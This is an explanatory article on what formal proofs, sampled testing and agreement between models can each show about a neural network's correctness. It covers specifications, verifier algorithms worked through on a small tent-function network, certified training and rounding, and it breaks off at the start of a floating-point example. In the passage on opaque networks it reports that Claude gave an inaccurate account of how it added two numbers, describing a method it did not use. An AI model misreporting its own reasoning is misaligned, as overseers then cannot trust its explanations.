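# Formal verification, statistical testing and model agreement as evidence that a neural network is correct

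## Proof, testing and agreement as evidence about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of animal the photograph might show. The function depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which a computer sets automatically from examples in a process called training. Three kinds of evidence bear on whether a network's answers are correct. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set. Tests on a sample of inputs can give an upper bound on how often the network fails. The network's answer can also agree with the answers of other networks, or with its own answer on another attempt. These kinds of evidence support different claims, and a network can pass any one of the three checks while failing the other two.

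### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b called biases, and applies a fixed activation function f, so its output is f(A·x + b). One widely used activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Without a nonlinear function between them, any number of layers could be replaced by a single linear formula.

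Three ReLU units are enough for a complete example. Let x lie between −2 and 2, and let

h(x) = ReLU(x+1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x−1).

| x | ReLU(x+1) | −2·ReLU(x) | ReLU(x−1) | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The graph is shaped like a tent. It is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1 and stays there. Each unit switches on at one corner, and its coefficient is the change of slope there: +1 at x = −1 (from 0 to 1), −2 at x = 0 (from 1 to −1) and +1 at x = 1 (from −1 to 0). Tent functions are standard building blocks in numerical engineering, and *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (He, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula of which h is a special case. The paper also notes that every ReLU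 network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. Large networks have very many pieces, in very many dimensions.

It is easy to see what h does because somebody chose its weights for a purpose. Bollig compares two networks to show how much harder this can be when the weights have no obvious purpose. Each has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has only 1, 0 and −1 as weights, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. Its output is close to the maximum for some inputs: it returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. But its output can never fall below 0.07, because the weights on its last layer are all positive and its final constant is 0.07. For −5 and −3 it returns 0.07 instead of −3. Three reasonable tests missed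 this error. A minute spent inspecting the weights reveals it, but only because there are so few of them.

### Training, test sets and ground truth

Training starts with examples, each paired with the answer that the developers take as right, called the label or ground truth. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the label, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. For a language model, much of the labelling is automatic, because the next word of an existing text serves as the label for the words before it. Developers then test the network on a test set of examples held back from training and report its accuracy, the share of test examples on which the output matches the label. Many networks now outperform people on this measure, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out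 that training gives no formal guarantee that the resulting behaviour is correct.

Ground-truth labels can also be wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of document pages, found errors in about 10.5 percent of the labels. A model that scores 98.8 percent on this benchmark disagrees with only 1.2 percent of the labels, so it must be reproducing most of the wrong ones and is marked correct each time. The audit also found that about 35 percent of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, so a network can get them right by recall. Such faults last because publishers freeze a benchmark's labels at release and because, as Land (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, later benchmarks copy them "errors and all".

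Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions written by experts. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. The increase may be overstated, because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116 and the auditors looked only at questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. A wrong label that the model happened to match would have stayed in. Even specialists find it hard to write a question with exactly one right answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gathered 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, and discovered only after the final runs that two of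 the problems left some conventions open. Their grading key allows for the conventions that the models chose.

### Three forms of claim

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Here f is the network, and φ(x, f(x)) means that the output f(x) is acceptable for the input x.

The universal claim is the one a proof supports:

for every x in S, φ(x, f(x)).

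S is a set of inputs that someone has to state in advance, and it is usually infinite. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, search for a counterexample, which is an x in S for which φ fails. If none exists, the claim holds. For h, S might be all numbers from −2 to 2, and φ the condition that the output lies between 0 and 1.

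The statistical claim comes from sampling:

with confidence 1 − α, the probability that φ(x, f(x)) fails, for x drawn from D, is at most p.

Here D is a distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. The confidence describes the procedure, which would give a false limit in at most a fraction α of many repetitions. Aviation has long used limits on the probability of failure. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the requirement that a function as critical as flight control fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. They propose that regulators also set a p for AI systems, which developers would have to show by sampling that their systems meet. They concede that the result is only as good as the sampling distribution. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, adds that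 such guarantees can miss rare events.

The agreement claim is the shortest:

A(x) = B(x),

where A and B are two networks, or two runs of the same one. It mentions neither a specification nor a distribution, and anyone who can run both models can check it at a given x. People also make it about a whole collection of inputs. Bollig lists agreement on every input in a set among the properties that one might want to prove, for instance before replacing a large network with a smaller and cheaper one. Even a proof of that kind is a proof that the two match, and leaves open whether either is right.

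### Why none of the claims implies another

Suppose the task is to compute the tent function, max(0, 1 − |x|), for inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2. The network h does this exactly, and variations on h that get some inputs wrong show how the three claims differ.

The network r(x) = ReLU(x+1) is h with two of its units removed. It gives the correct output for every x from −2 to 0, which can be proved in one line. Above zero its output keeps rising, so it is wrong on half of all inputs. At x = 1, for example, it returns 2 where h returns 0. The universal claim is therefore true on its set S, even though r does not have a low failure rate or agree with h. A proof does settle the statistical claim if the specification is the same and D never produces an input outside S. Even then, it may not settle agreement, because a loose specification allows different answers. For example, h and a network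 that always returns 0 both keep their output between 0 and 1, but they differ at h's peak.

Adding a spike to h gives the network s(x) = h(x) + h(1000·(x − 1.5)), where the added term is zero except within 0.001 of x = 1.5. This network is wrong on one input in 2,000. The claim that it fails at most 1 percent of the time is therefore true, and a large enough random sample will usually support it. A thousand random tests would find no failure about 61 percent of the time. But s(1.5) is 1 and the right answer is 0, so the universal claim is false, and s disagrees with h at that point.

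The spike is contrived, but ordinary training produces milder versions of it. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. They also proved that more data does not solve this problem in general. If all one knows about the target is that some ReLU network of a given size computes it, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error at every input grows exponentially with the number of input variables and layers. With 15 input variables and seven layers, it can exceed the number of atoms in the universe.

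Two networks can agree on every input and both be wrong. The network 2·ReLU(0.5x + 0.5) has different weights from r but gives the same output for every x, so both are wrong on the same half of the range. Something similar happens in real models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) altered the inputs to language models in ways that should either leave the answer unchanged, as a paraphrase should, or change it predictably. They then checked whether the answers stayed consistent. In about 27 percent of their test groups, the answers passed this check even though the original answer did not match its label.

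### How a trained network differs from a written program

A trained network raises two difficulties that an ordinary program usually does not: people can't read its rule in the code, and the right answer may not be known independently of the network. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of an ordinary function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100, in which case it must also be divisible by 400. A person wrote this rule into the code, so another person can check the code against it. The right answer for 1900 is also known independently of the program, so a test can compare the program's output with it. Safety-critical industries rely heavily on both readable rules and independently known answers. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, requires a development record that others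 can trace from start to finish.

Nobody wrote the rules that a trained network follows. Bollig observes that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions and is in that respect as open to mathematical analysis as any program, but the instructions are multiplications by learned weights, and reading them explains little. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a method that no engineer designed, found in the company's model Claude. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When Claude was asked how it got the result, its answer instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing computations on prompts of a few dozen words took Anthropic's researchers hours and captured only a fraction of what the model was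 doing.

The other difficulty is that often nobody can specify the right answer. A person can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, but it is much harder to define the set of all such photographs in terms of pixel values, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. With language models, even a single output can be hard to judge. A request for a summary has many acceptable answers, and Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that human labellers may not agree on what "correct" looks like.

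A network can be opaque even when its task is easy to specify. One trained to recognise leap years would be as opaque as any other, but its specification would fit in a sentence, so there would be a definite statement to prove. No such specification exists for a classifier of dogs, so a universal claim about it has to concern something narrower, such as whether its answer stays the same under small changes to a picture. A statistical claim requires only that somebody can judge each sampled output. Once the model is in use, even those judgements are usually missing because inputs arrive without labels, and comparing the model's answers with other answers may be the only check available.

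## Specifications for neural networks

A proof about a network starts from a specification, which verification researchers usually write in two parts. An input condition P picks out the inputs that matter, and an output condition Q states what the network may return for them. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the resulting claim as

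for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

This is the same universal claim, with P defining the set S. Both conditions are mostly simple limits on numbers or comparisons between numbers. If no input satisfies P, the claim is true of every network, so a mistake in P can let a proof succeed without showing anything about the network.

### A rule for an aircraft controller

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (their distance, angles and speeds) and return one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right, or clear of conflict. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for the benchmark. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

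A verifier needs numbers in place of words such as "directly ahead". The benchmark therefore gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each of the five measurements:

P(x): l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁, …, l₅ ≤ x₅ ≤ u₅

Q(f(x)): f(x) is not "clear of conflict".

For example, a narrow interval around zero for the angle to the intruder means "directly ahead". Property 3 does not cover encounters just outside the intervals, however similar. It also leaves most of the task unspecified. A network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy it but be useless as a controller. But any counterexample is a real mistake, because no acceptable controller would report that an aircraft's path is clear when another is coming straight at it.

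### Monotonicity

Other rules compare two outputs of the same network. Suppose that a network scores loan applications from two numbers, income and debt. The lender may not know the right score for any applicant, but can still insist that the score never falls when income rises and debt stays the same. In symbols, with income first and debt second:

for all x and x′, if x₁ ≤ x₁′ and x₂ = x₂′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

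A function with this property is monotone in its first input, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs. The network r(x) = ReLU(x+1) above is monotone because it never decreases. The tent function h is not, since h(0) = 1 and h(1) = 0. Yet h was correct for its task, while r was wrong on half the inputs. So only somebody who knows the task can decide whether its specification should require monotonicity.

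A comparison of two outputs does not fit a claim about one input and one output. Verifiers read their questions in a standard language, VNN-LIB, and its first version allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one file, which meant that the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, remove the restriction. Apart from a line giving the version, the lender's rule could look like this:

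```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (>  B[0] D[0]))
```

The words "equal-to f" mean that both declarations refer to the same network, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. The three assertions describe a violation of the rule, in which applicant A earns no more than applicant C and has the same debt but gets a higher score. If the verifier shows that no pair of applicants satisfies all three, the network is monotone in income.

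The word "real" also specifies the kind of arithmetic that the proof assumes. Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact, so a property they report as proved can fail on the machine. The first version of VNN-LIB gave users no way to specify which arithmetic they meant. In the new version, users who write "real" choose exact arithmetic and accept that risk. Roy and colleagues also gave the language a formal grammar and a mathematical meaning. The first version had neither, and developers of different verifiers had been implementing incompatible variants of it.

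### Local robustness

For image classifiers, researchers most often specify that small changes to a picture should not change the answer. The interest in this property goes back to the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice could make very accurate networks switch to a wrong class. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Let class(x) be the label to which the network gives its highest score for picture x. The network is locally robust at x if

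for every x′ with dist(x′, x) ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

The user chooses the limit ε and the way to measure distance. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.03. This condition takes one line to write in mathematics, but a couple of thousand lines in the first version of VNN-LIB for a small image, because the language has to list the pixels one by one.

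The definition of local robustness does not include the correct label. A network that classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, and still does so under every small change to the picture, is locally robust at that picture. A proof of local robustness shows only that the network assigns the same label throughout a small neighbourhood of the input.

It also covers only the neighbourhoods someone has chosen. Ideally, P would hold for exactly the pictures the network might receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. Specifications usually use small regions around the training examples instead. A new photograph of a dog will normally lie outside all of these regions, since even a slight shift of the camera changes many pixels by more than ε.

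### The specification argument

Property 3 leaves out most of what a controller should do, and local robustness leaves out the right answer. One can argue from such cases that guarantees for deep networks fail before any computation starts:

1. A proof of correctness needs a specification of correctness.
2. People use deep networks for tasks for which nobody can write such a specification.
3. Therefore, whatever a verifier proves about a deep network is a substitute for correctness.

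Mangal, Nori and Orso assert in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people turn to neural networks "exactly when such logical correctness specifications are unavailable" and they have only a set of examples.

Any proof about software needs a specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several processes share. Before proving anything about it, people must decide which property to prove, such as memory safety or first-in-first-out order, and whether a request for memory can fail. Testing requires only a judgement of whether each sampled output is correct, so Mangal and colleagues go too far when they say that it needs a specification too.

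Much of what deep networks do, such as classifying dogs, has no complete specification. But when developers retrain a network, or round its weights to save memory, the new version can be completely specified by requiring it to give the same answers as the old one. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a declaration for this case, in which two networks have the same structure but different weights. The specification is exact, though it also requires the new network to reproduce any errors of the old one.

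The conclusion therefore holds for perception and language, where most of the interest in deep networks lies. Proofs about a substitute specification can still rule out real dangers. Property 3 is a partial specification, a condition that every correct controller must meet, and so are safety limits on a controller's outputs. An engineer may not know the best steering angle for every situation but still know that some angles would roll the car over at high speed. A proof that the network never returns such an angle is useful, even though it does not show that the car goes where it should. Safety also depends on the rest of the system, because the proof covers only how the network responds to the numbers it receives. If a faulty sensor reports half the true speed, the network can keep to the limit for the reported speed and the car can still roll over.

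Mangal and colleagues prefer a specification that limits how often a network misbehaves. Because training is partly random, they argue, a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. They suggest that a network that lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. This specification is statistical, so it requires knowing how often each input occurs, which a universal specification does not.

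### Specifying harm in a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious way round the problem, in which the specification covers the effects of an AI system's actions instead of its outputs. The specification would state which effects count as harm, so nobody would have to define a good answer. A mathematical model of the world would predict the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier would prove that, within the model, the system does not cause harm.

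Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification works by deduction from fully specified rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and collecting enough to support a strong guarantee would be very difficult. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of the approach have mostly dismissed them.

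Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that specifying biological harm would require knowing what the molecules in a human body do. Researchers do not know the function of much human RNA, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that filling in the missing science would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Advocates of provable safety who replied to Dickson accepted many of the specific points but drew a different conclusion. They argued that tests can bound the error rate only while real use resembles the tests, and that attackers look for unusual inputs that no tester tried. They expected AI to make attackers much more capable, but also to make proofs much easier to produce. Another participant was not persuaded, because chip designers can still formally verify only small parts of their designs, even though they work with discrete zeros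 and ones and have strong incentives to make the designs easy to check.

The point about attackers is a good reason to want a guarantee, but neither it nor easier proofs would supply the missing rules of biology. The proposal looks most plausible where the relevant part of the world is small and well understood, such as the motion of two aircraft, and least plausible for a general-purpose system that could do harm in ways nobody has listed.

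### Counterexamples that are not errors

A counterexample to Property 3 is always a mistake by the network. Local robustness is a weaker substitute, because a network can violate it and still be right. For example, a handwritten 0 with a small tail could pass for a 6. If the verifier darkens a few pixels and the network changes its answer from 0 to 6, the verifier reports a violation, even though the altered picture looks like a 6 and a person might have changed their answer too.

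Afzal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They define an oracle as a function that gives each picture the set of labels an expert would accept, so an ambiguous digit might get both 0 and 6. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's answer for the altered picture is in that set. Since no expert could look at thousands of pictures, they used other neural networks as the oracle, nine for handwritten digits and 13 for small colour photographs. A label normally counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, chose it.

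The paper applies a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to three digit networks and three photograph networks. The ensemble classified 190 of the 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7 percent) and 75 of the 2,231 for photographs (3.4 percent) as false positives. The rates quoted in the paper, 6.9 percent for digits and 1.95 percent for photographs, each match only one network.

The researchers then judged the counterexamples for one digit network by eye, which makes it possible to check the ensemble against people:

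| | People: answer acceptable | People: answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble: answer acceptable | 35 | 13 |
| Ensemble: answer wrong | 44 | 603 |

People accepted the network's answer in 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4 percent. (The paper gives 12.86 percent, which does not match its own counts.) The ensemble identified fewer than half of those 79 and wrongly accepted 13 real errors, so it was a poor substitute for human judgement on the ambiguous pictures for which it was needed. The people were the researchers themselves, and others might have judged differently. Still, almost nine in ten counterexamples were real errors, so local robustness is a fair substitute for correctness on these pictures and at this small ε.

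A final experiment made the ensemble part of the specification, so the verifier searched only for altered pictures to which the network gave a label that the ensemble had not accepted for the original. For the same digit network, the share of false positives fell to 3.2 percent (22 of 682), and the number of pictures for which the verifier found a proof rose from 294 to 307. These proofs are as rigorous as before, but they now show that the network stays within the labels that enough other classifiers chose. If three of the nine classifiers make the same mistake about a picture, the specification permits that mistake.

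### Proofs about ordinary software

Specifications are much easier to find for ordinary software than for neural networks, and AI has recently made the proofs far easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take experts years.

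The specifications for the proofs came from existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to find failures. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

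The proofs cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. The choice of processor is not a limit in principle. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. The choice of property matters more, because a library that never crashes can still return the wrong result every time.

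AI can prove more when people have written down what the correct result is. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved that the machine code of the messaging protocol Signal has key security properties, including authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of unproved specifications and processor rules that readers have to trust.

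Errors can go unnoticed in that trusted part. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked an AI system to formalize the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, concludes that people should stop speaking of "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been proved. Keles adds that correctness is harder to define the closer software is to its users. For example, it is clearly defined for a database but not for a user interface.

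None of this applies to learned weights. The program that runs a neural network is ordinary software, and Claude could probably prove that it never crashes. But the program treats the weights as data, so a proof that covers every possible weight file covers random numbers as well as trained weights, and cannot show whether the network recognises dogs. Proving that the answers are correct would require a specification of correct answers, and no fuzz test or published standard provides one for photographs of dogs.

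## How a verifier proves a property of a network

Unlike a dog classifier, the tent function h has a specification that fits on one line: for every x from −2 to 2, h(x) ≤ 1. The graph of h shows this clearly, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to derive the bound from the weights. Because h has only three units, every step can be worked out on paper, and verifiers for much larger networks take the same steps.

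The online guide *The Verification Problem* lists verified, falsified and unknown as the three answers a verifier can return. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Neither is enough alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "verified" leaves no question open but is not sound. Most verifiers also run a quick search for counterexamples, known as an adversarial attack, before they attempt a proof. A counterexample shows that the property is false, but the property may still be false if the attack finds none.

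### A proof that h never exceeds 1

Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the outputs of the three units, so that h = y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃. Interval arithmetic, the method that requires the least computation, tracks the smallest and largest possible values through the network.

| Unit | Range of its input | Range of its output |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ = ReLU(x+1) | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| y₂ = ReLU(x) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| y₃ = ReLU(x−1) | −3 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

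The largest value that these ranges allow is

h ≤ 3 − 2·0 + 1 = 4.

This is true but too weak, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for all three units receiving the same x. For y₁ to be 3, x must be 2, and for y₂ to be 0, x must be 0 or less.

A linear relaxation keeps track of x. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU then lies below the straight line through its two end points, and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1:

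αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These constraints contain every behaviour of the unit, and some that it doesn't have. Since h adds y₁ and y₃, an upper bound on h needs their upper lines. It subtracts y₂, which therefore needs its lower line:

y₁ ≤ 3(x + 2)/4 = 0.75x + 1.5

y₂ ≥ αx

y₃ ≤ 1(x + 2)/4 = 0.25x + 0.5

Adding them up gives

h ≤ (0.75x + 1.5) − 2αx + (0.25x + 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + 2.

For x between −2 and 2, the right-hand side is at most 2 + 2·|1 − 2α|. With α = 0 or α = 1, this is 4 again. With α = 1/2, the x cancels and the bound is h ≤ 2, the best that any α can give. Using both lower lines at once, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x, does not tighten the bound, because at x = 0 the constraints still allow y₁ = 1.5, y₂ = 0 and y₃ = 0.5, which add up to 2.

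To do better, the verifier splits the question into two cases, according to whether the middle unit is off or on.

If −2 ≤ x ≤ 0, the middle unit is off, so y₂ = 0. The input x − 1 is negative, so y₃ = 0. The input x + 1 lies between −1 and 1, so y₁ ≤ 1. Therefore

h ≤ 1 − 2·0 + 0 = 1.

If 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, the middle unit is on, so y₂ = x. The input x + 1 is positive, so y₁ = x + 1. The input x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line gives y₃ ≤ 1(x − 1 + 1)/2 = x/2. Therefore

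h ≤ (x + 1) − 2x + x/2 = 1 − x/2 ≤ 1.

The two cases cover every x from −2 to 2, so the proof is complete. Splitting a question into cases and bounding each until all are settled is called branch and bound. It needs good bounds as well as enough cases. A verifier that used only interval arithmetic and kept halving the range of x would never prove h ≤ 1. On a piece from 0 to w, it would find y₁ ≤ 1 + w and y₂ ≥ 0, and so could prove only h ≤ 1 + w. With pieces 0.01 wide, for example, it could prove h ≤ 1.01.

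### The same steps in real verifiers

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, looks for a counterexample with an extension of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It starts by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that need not satisfy the ReLU function. For h, it might propose x = 0, y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0 and y₃ = 0.5, which makes h equal to 1.5. But the third unit's input is −1, so its output should be 0. Reluplex changes y₃ to 0, which lowers h to 1, and looks for another candidate. If it has to correct the same unit too often, it handles the cases where that unit is on and off separately. Because it can do this for every unit if necessary, the method is complete in exact arithmetic.

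Other complete verifiers hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable a that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. For the middle unit of h the constraints are

y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x, y₂ ≤ 2a, y₂ ≤ x + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y₂ = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y₂ = x. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints allow y₂ to be as large as x/2 + 1, which is the upper line of the relaxation. The solver starts from this easier problem and then branches on the values of a.

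*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used this encoding in a verifier called MIPVerify, which ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Part of the gain comes from a preparatory step that bounds the input of each unit, first with intervals, then with a relaxation, and finally with a time-limited attempt at the full problem (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021). A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no variable a. In the proof above, y₁ dropped out in the same way once x was at least 0.

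CROWN applies the linear relaxation to networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The method is incomplete because the lines may leave a gap like the one between 2 and 1.

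The verifier α,β-CROWN closes such gaps by adding branch and bound. Its developers describe it in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report of a yearly competition that the tool won. The α in the name is the slope of the lower line, which the program adjusts step by step to improve the bound. For h, the slope would reach 1/2.

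The β handles splits. In a deep network, "this unit is on" is a condition on a value in the middle of the network, so the verifier cannot express it by simply shortening an input's range. The right-hand case above shows how β accounts for the condition instead. The upper bound 1 − x/2 is at most 1 only because x ≥ 0, and over the whole range from −2 to 2 it would reach 2. When x ≥ 0, adding βx for any positive β can only raise the bound, so it remains valid. With β = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1 over the whole range.

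Another family of verifiers computes the set of all outputs that the network can reach and compares it with the specification. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, represent such sets as star sets, which consist of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. The inputs of h form a star with centre 0, one direction and a single coefficient t between −2 and 2. A layer's multiplication and addition turn a star into another star. A ReLU whose input can change sign cuts it in two, and h ends up with four pieces:

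| Range of t | Output |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | t + 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 − t |
| 1 to 2 | 0 |

Together the pieces cover exactly the outputs from 0 to 1, which proves 0 ≤ h ≤ 1. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units that change sign. A zonotope is a simpler set whose coefficients each range independently between −1 and 1. It cannot represent a cut, so a verifier that uses zonotopes encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines. For h this again gives an upper bound of 2.

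### Training a network to be verifiable

How hard a proof is depends on the weights as well as on the function. The network

k(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

also computes the tent function. For x from −2 to 2, the two inner units return values between 0 and 2, so the outer unit's input lies between −3 and 1 and its output between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic, which could not prove h ≤ 1 with any number of splits, proves the same property of k in one pass.

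Certified training searches for weights of this kind. Ordinary training penalises a wrong answer on the example. Certified training also computes bounds for a neighbourhood of the example and penalises the worst output those bounds allow, so the weights move towards values that give tight bounds. A related method penalises units whose input can change sign, since the verifier may have to split on each of them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, combined such a penalty with training on adversarial attacks. They could prove robustness for 94.63 percent of handwritten digits from MNIST when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and for 44.73 percent of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 2/255.

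One can also train a network so that its scores change only slowly with the input. A number L that limits how fast the gap between two scores can change is called a Lipschitz constant. If the top score leads every other score by more than L·ε, no change of size ε can alter the answer. This check takes milliseconds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports results for networks trained this way, measuring the size of a change as the straight-line distance between two pictures:

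| Pictures | ε | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% |

The proofs in the last column assume exact arithmetic. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 correctly, so 57.74 percent is a poor result. Part of the difference arises because the best networks have a structure suited to images, which Murray's lack. Training for certifiability can also be expected to lower accuracy somewhat, since a network whose scores change slowly has trouble separating similar pictures from different classes. The training still leaves a gap between what is true and what the method can prove. On CIFAR-10, attacks changed the network's answer for at least 33.4 percent of the pictures and the check certified 46.12 percent,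 which leaves about a fifth undecided.

### How rounding can defeat a proof

The proof about h assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. To see what this can do to a proof, add some constants to h:

q(x) = h(x) + 1 − ((2^24 + 1) − 2^24).

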